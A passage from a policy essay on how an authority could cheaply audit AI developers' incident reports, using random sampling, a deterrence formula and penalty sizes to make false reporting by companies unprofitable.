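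In a pilot from 2027 to 2030, Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. This should keep out unqualified assessors, but if developers can choose among the approved organisations, they may still pick the most lenient.

### The cost of checking

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of an AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Checking a single incident report might cost less, although the computing alone for METR and Redwood's work was worth about $400,000. If each check cost $500,000 and developers filed 80 reports a year, checking them all would cost $40 million a year.

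An authority could instead check a random sample of reports and penalise false ones. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on making AI agents' reasons checkable, gives a formula for when lying stops being worthwhile. Suppose a developer gains V from a false report if nobody catches it, loses L if somebody does, and has a probability p of being caught. Its average gain from the false report is (1 − p)V − pL. If false and honest reports cost the same to write, the developer no longer gains by lying once p reaches V/(V + L).

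Suppose that leaving out an early alert would save a developer $2 million in lawsuits and lost business. With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum under California's law, the authority would have to catch two in three false reports to cancel out the expected gain. With a penalty of $18 million, it would have to catch only one in ten. If an audit finds a false statement 80% of the time, the authority could catch that many by auditing one report in eight (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1). It would then carry out ten audits a year and spend $5 million, instead of the $40 million it would cost to audit every report.

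The result depends heavily on how thorough the audits are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one audit and 69% over three. If the authority checked 8 of 20 claims in each report it selected, it would catch a single false claim 4% of the time (0.125 × 0.32), and the penalty would have to rise to $48 million. The authority would do better to always check the claims that developers have most reason to distort, such as the date of the first warning.

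Large penalties can also lead the authority to inspect less often. In standard models of inspection, it cuts back enough that companies break the rules as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspection, although offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by requiring the authority to audit a fixed share of reports.

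Random selection works less well for a developer that files few reports. If the authority audited one report in eight, a developer that filed five a year would have a 51% chance (0.875^5) of facing no audit that year. The authority should therefore investigate every very serious incident and use random selection for the rest.

Auditing the filed reports also can't reveal incidents that the developer never reported. An inspector could look for them by reading the transcripts of randomly selected test runs, including runs in which nobody had noticed a problem.

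The penalty should apply only when a developer knew a statement was false, or failed to correct it after finding out. If the authority also fined developers for honest early mistakes, they would have a reason to write vaguely, and an auditor would find fewer claims specific enough to test.
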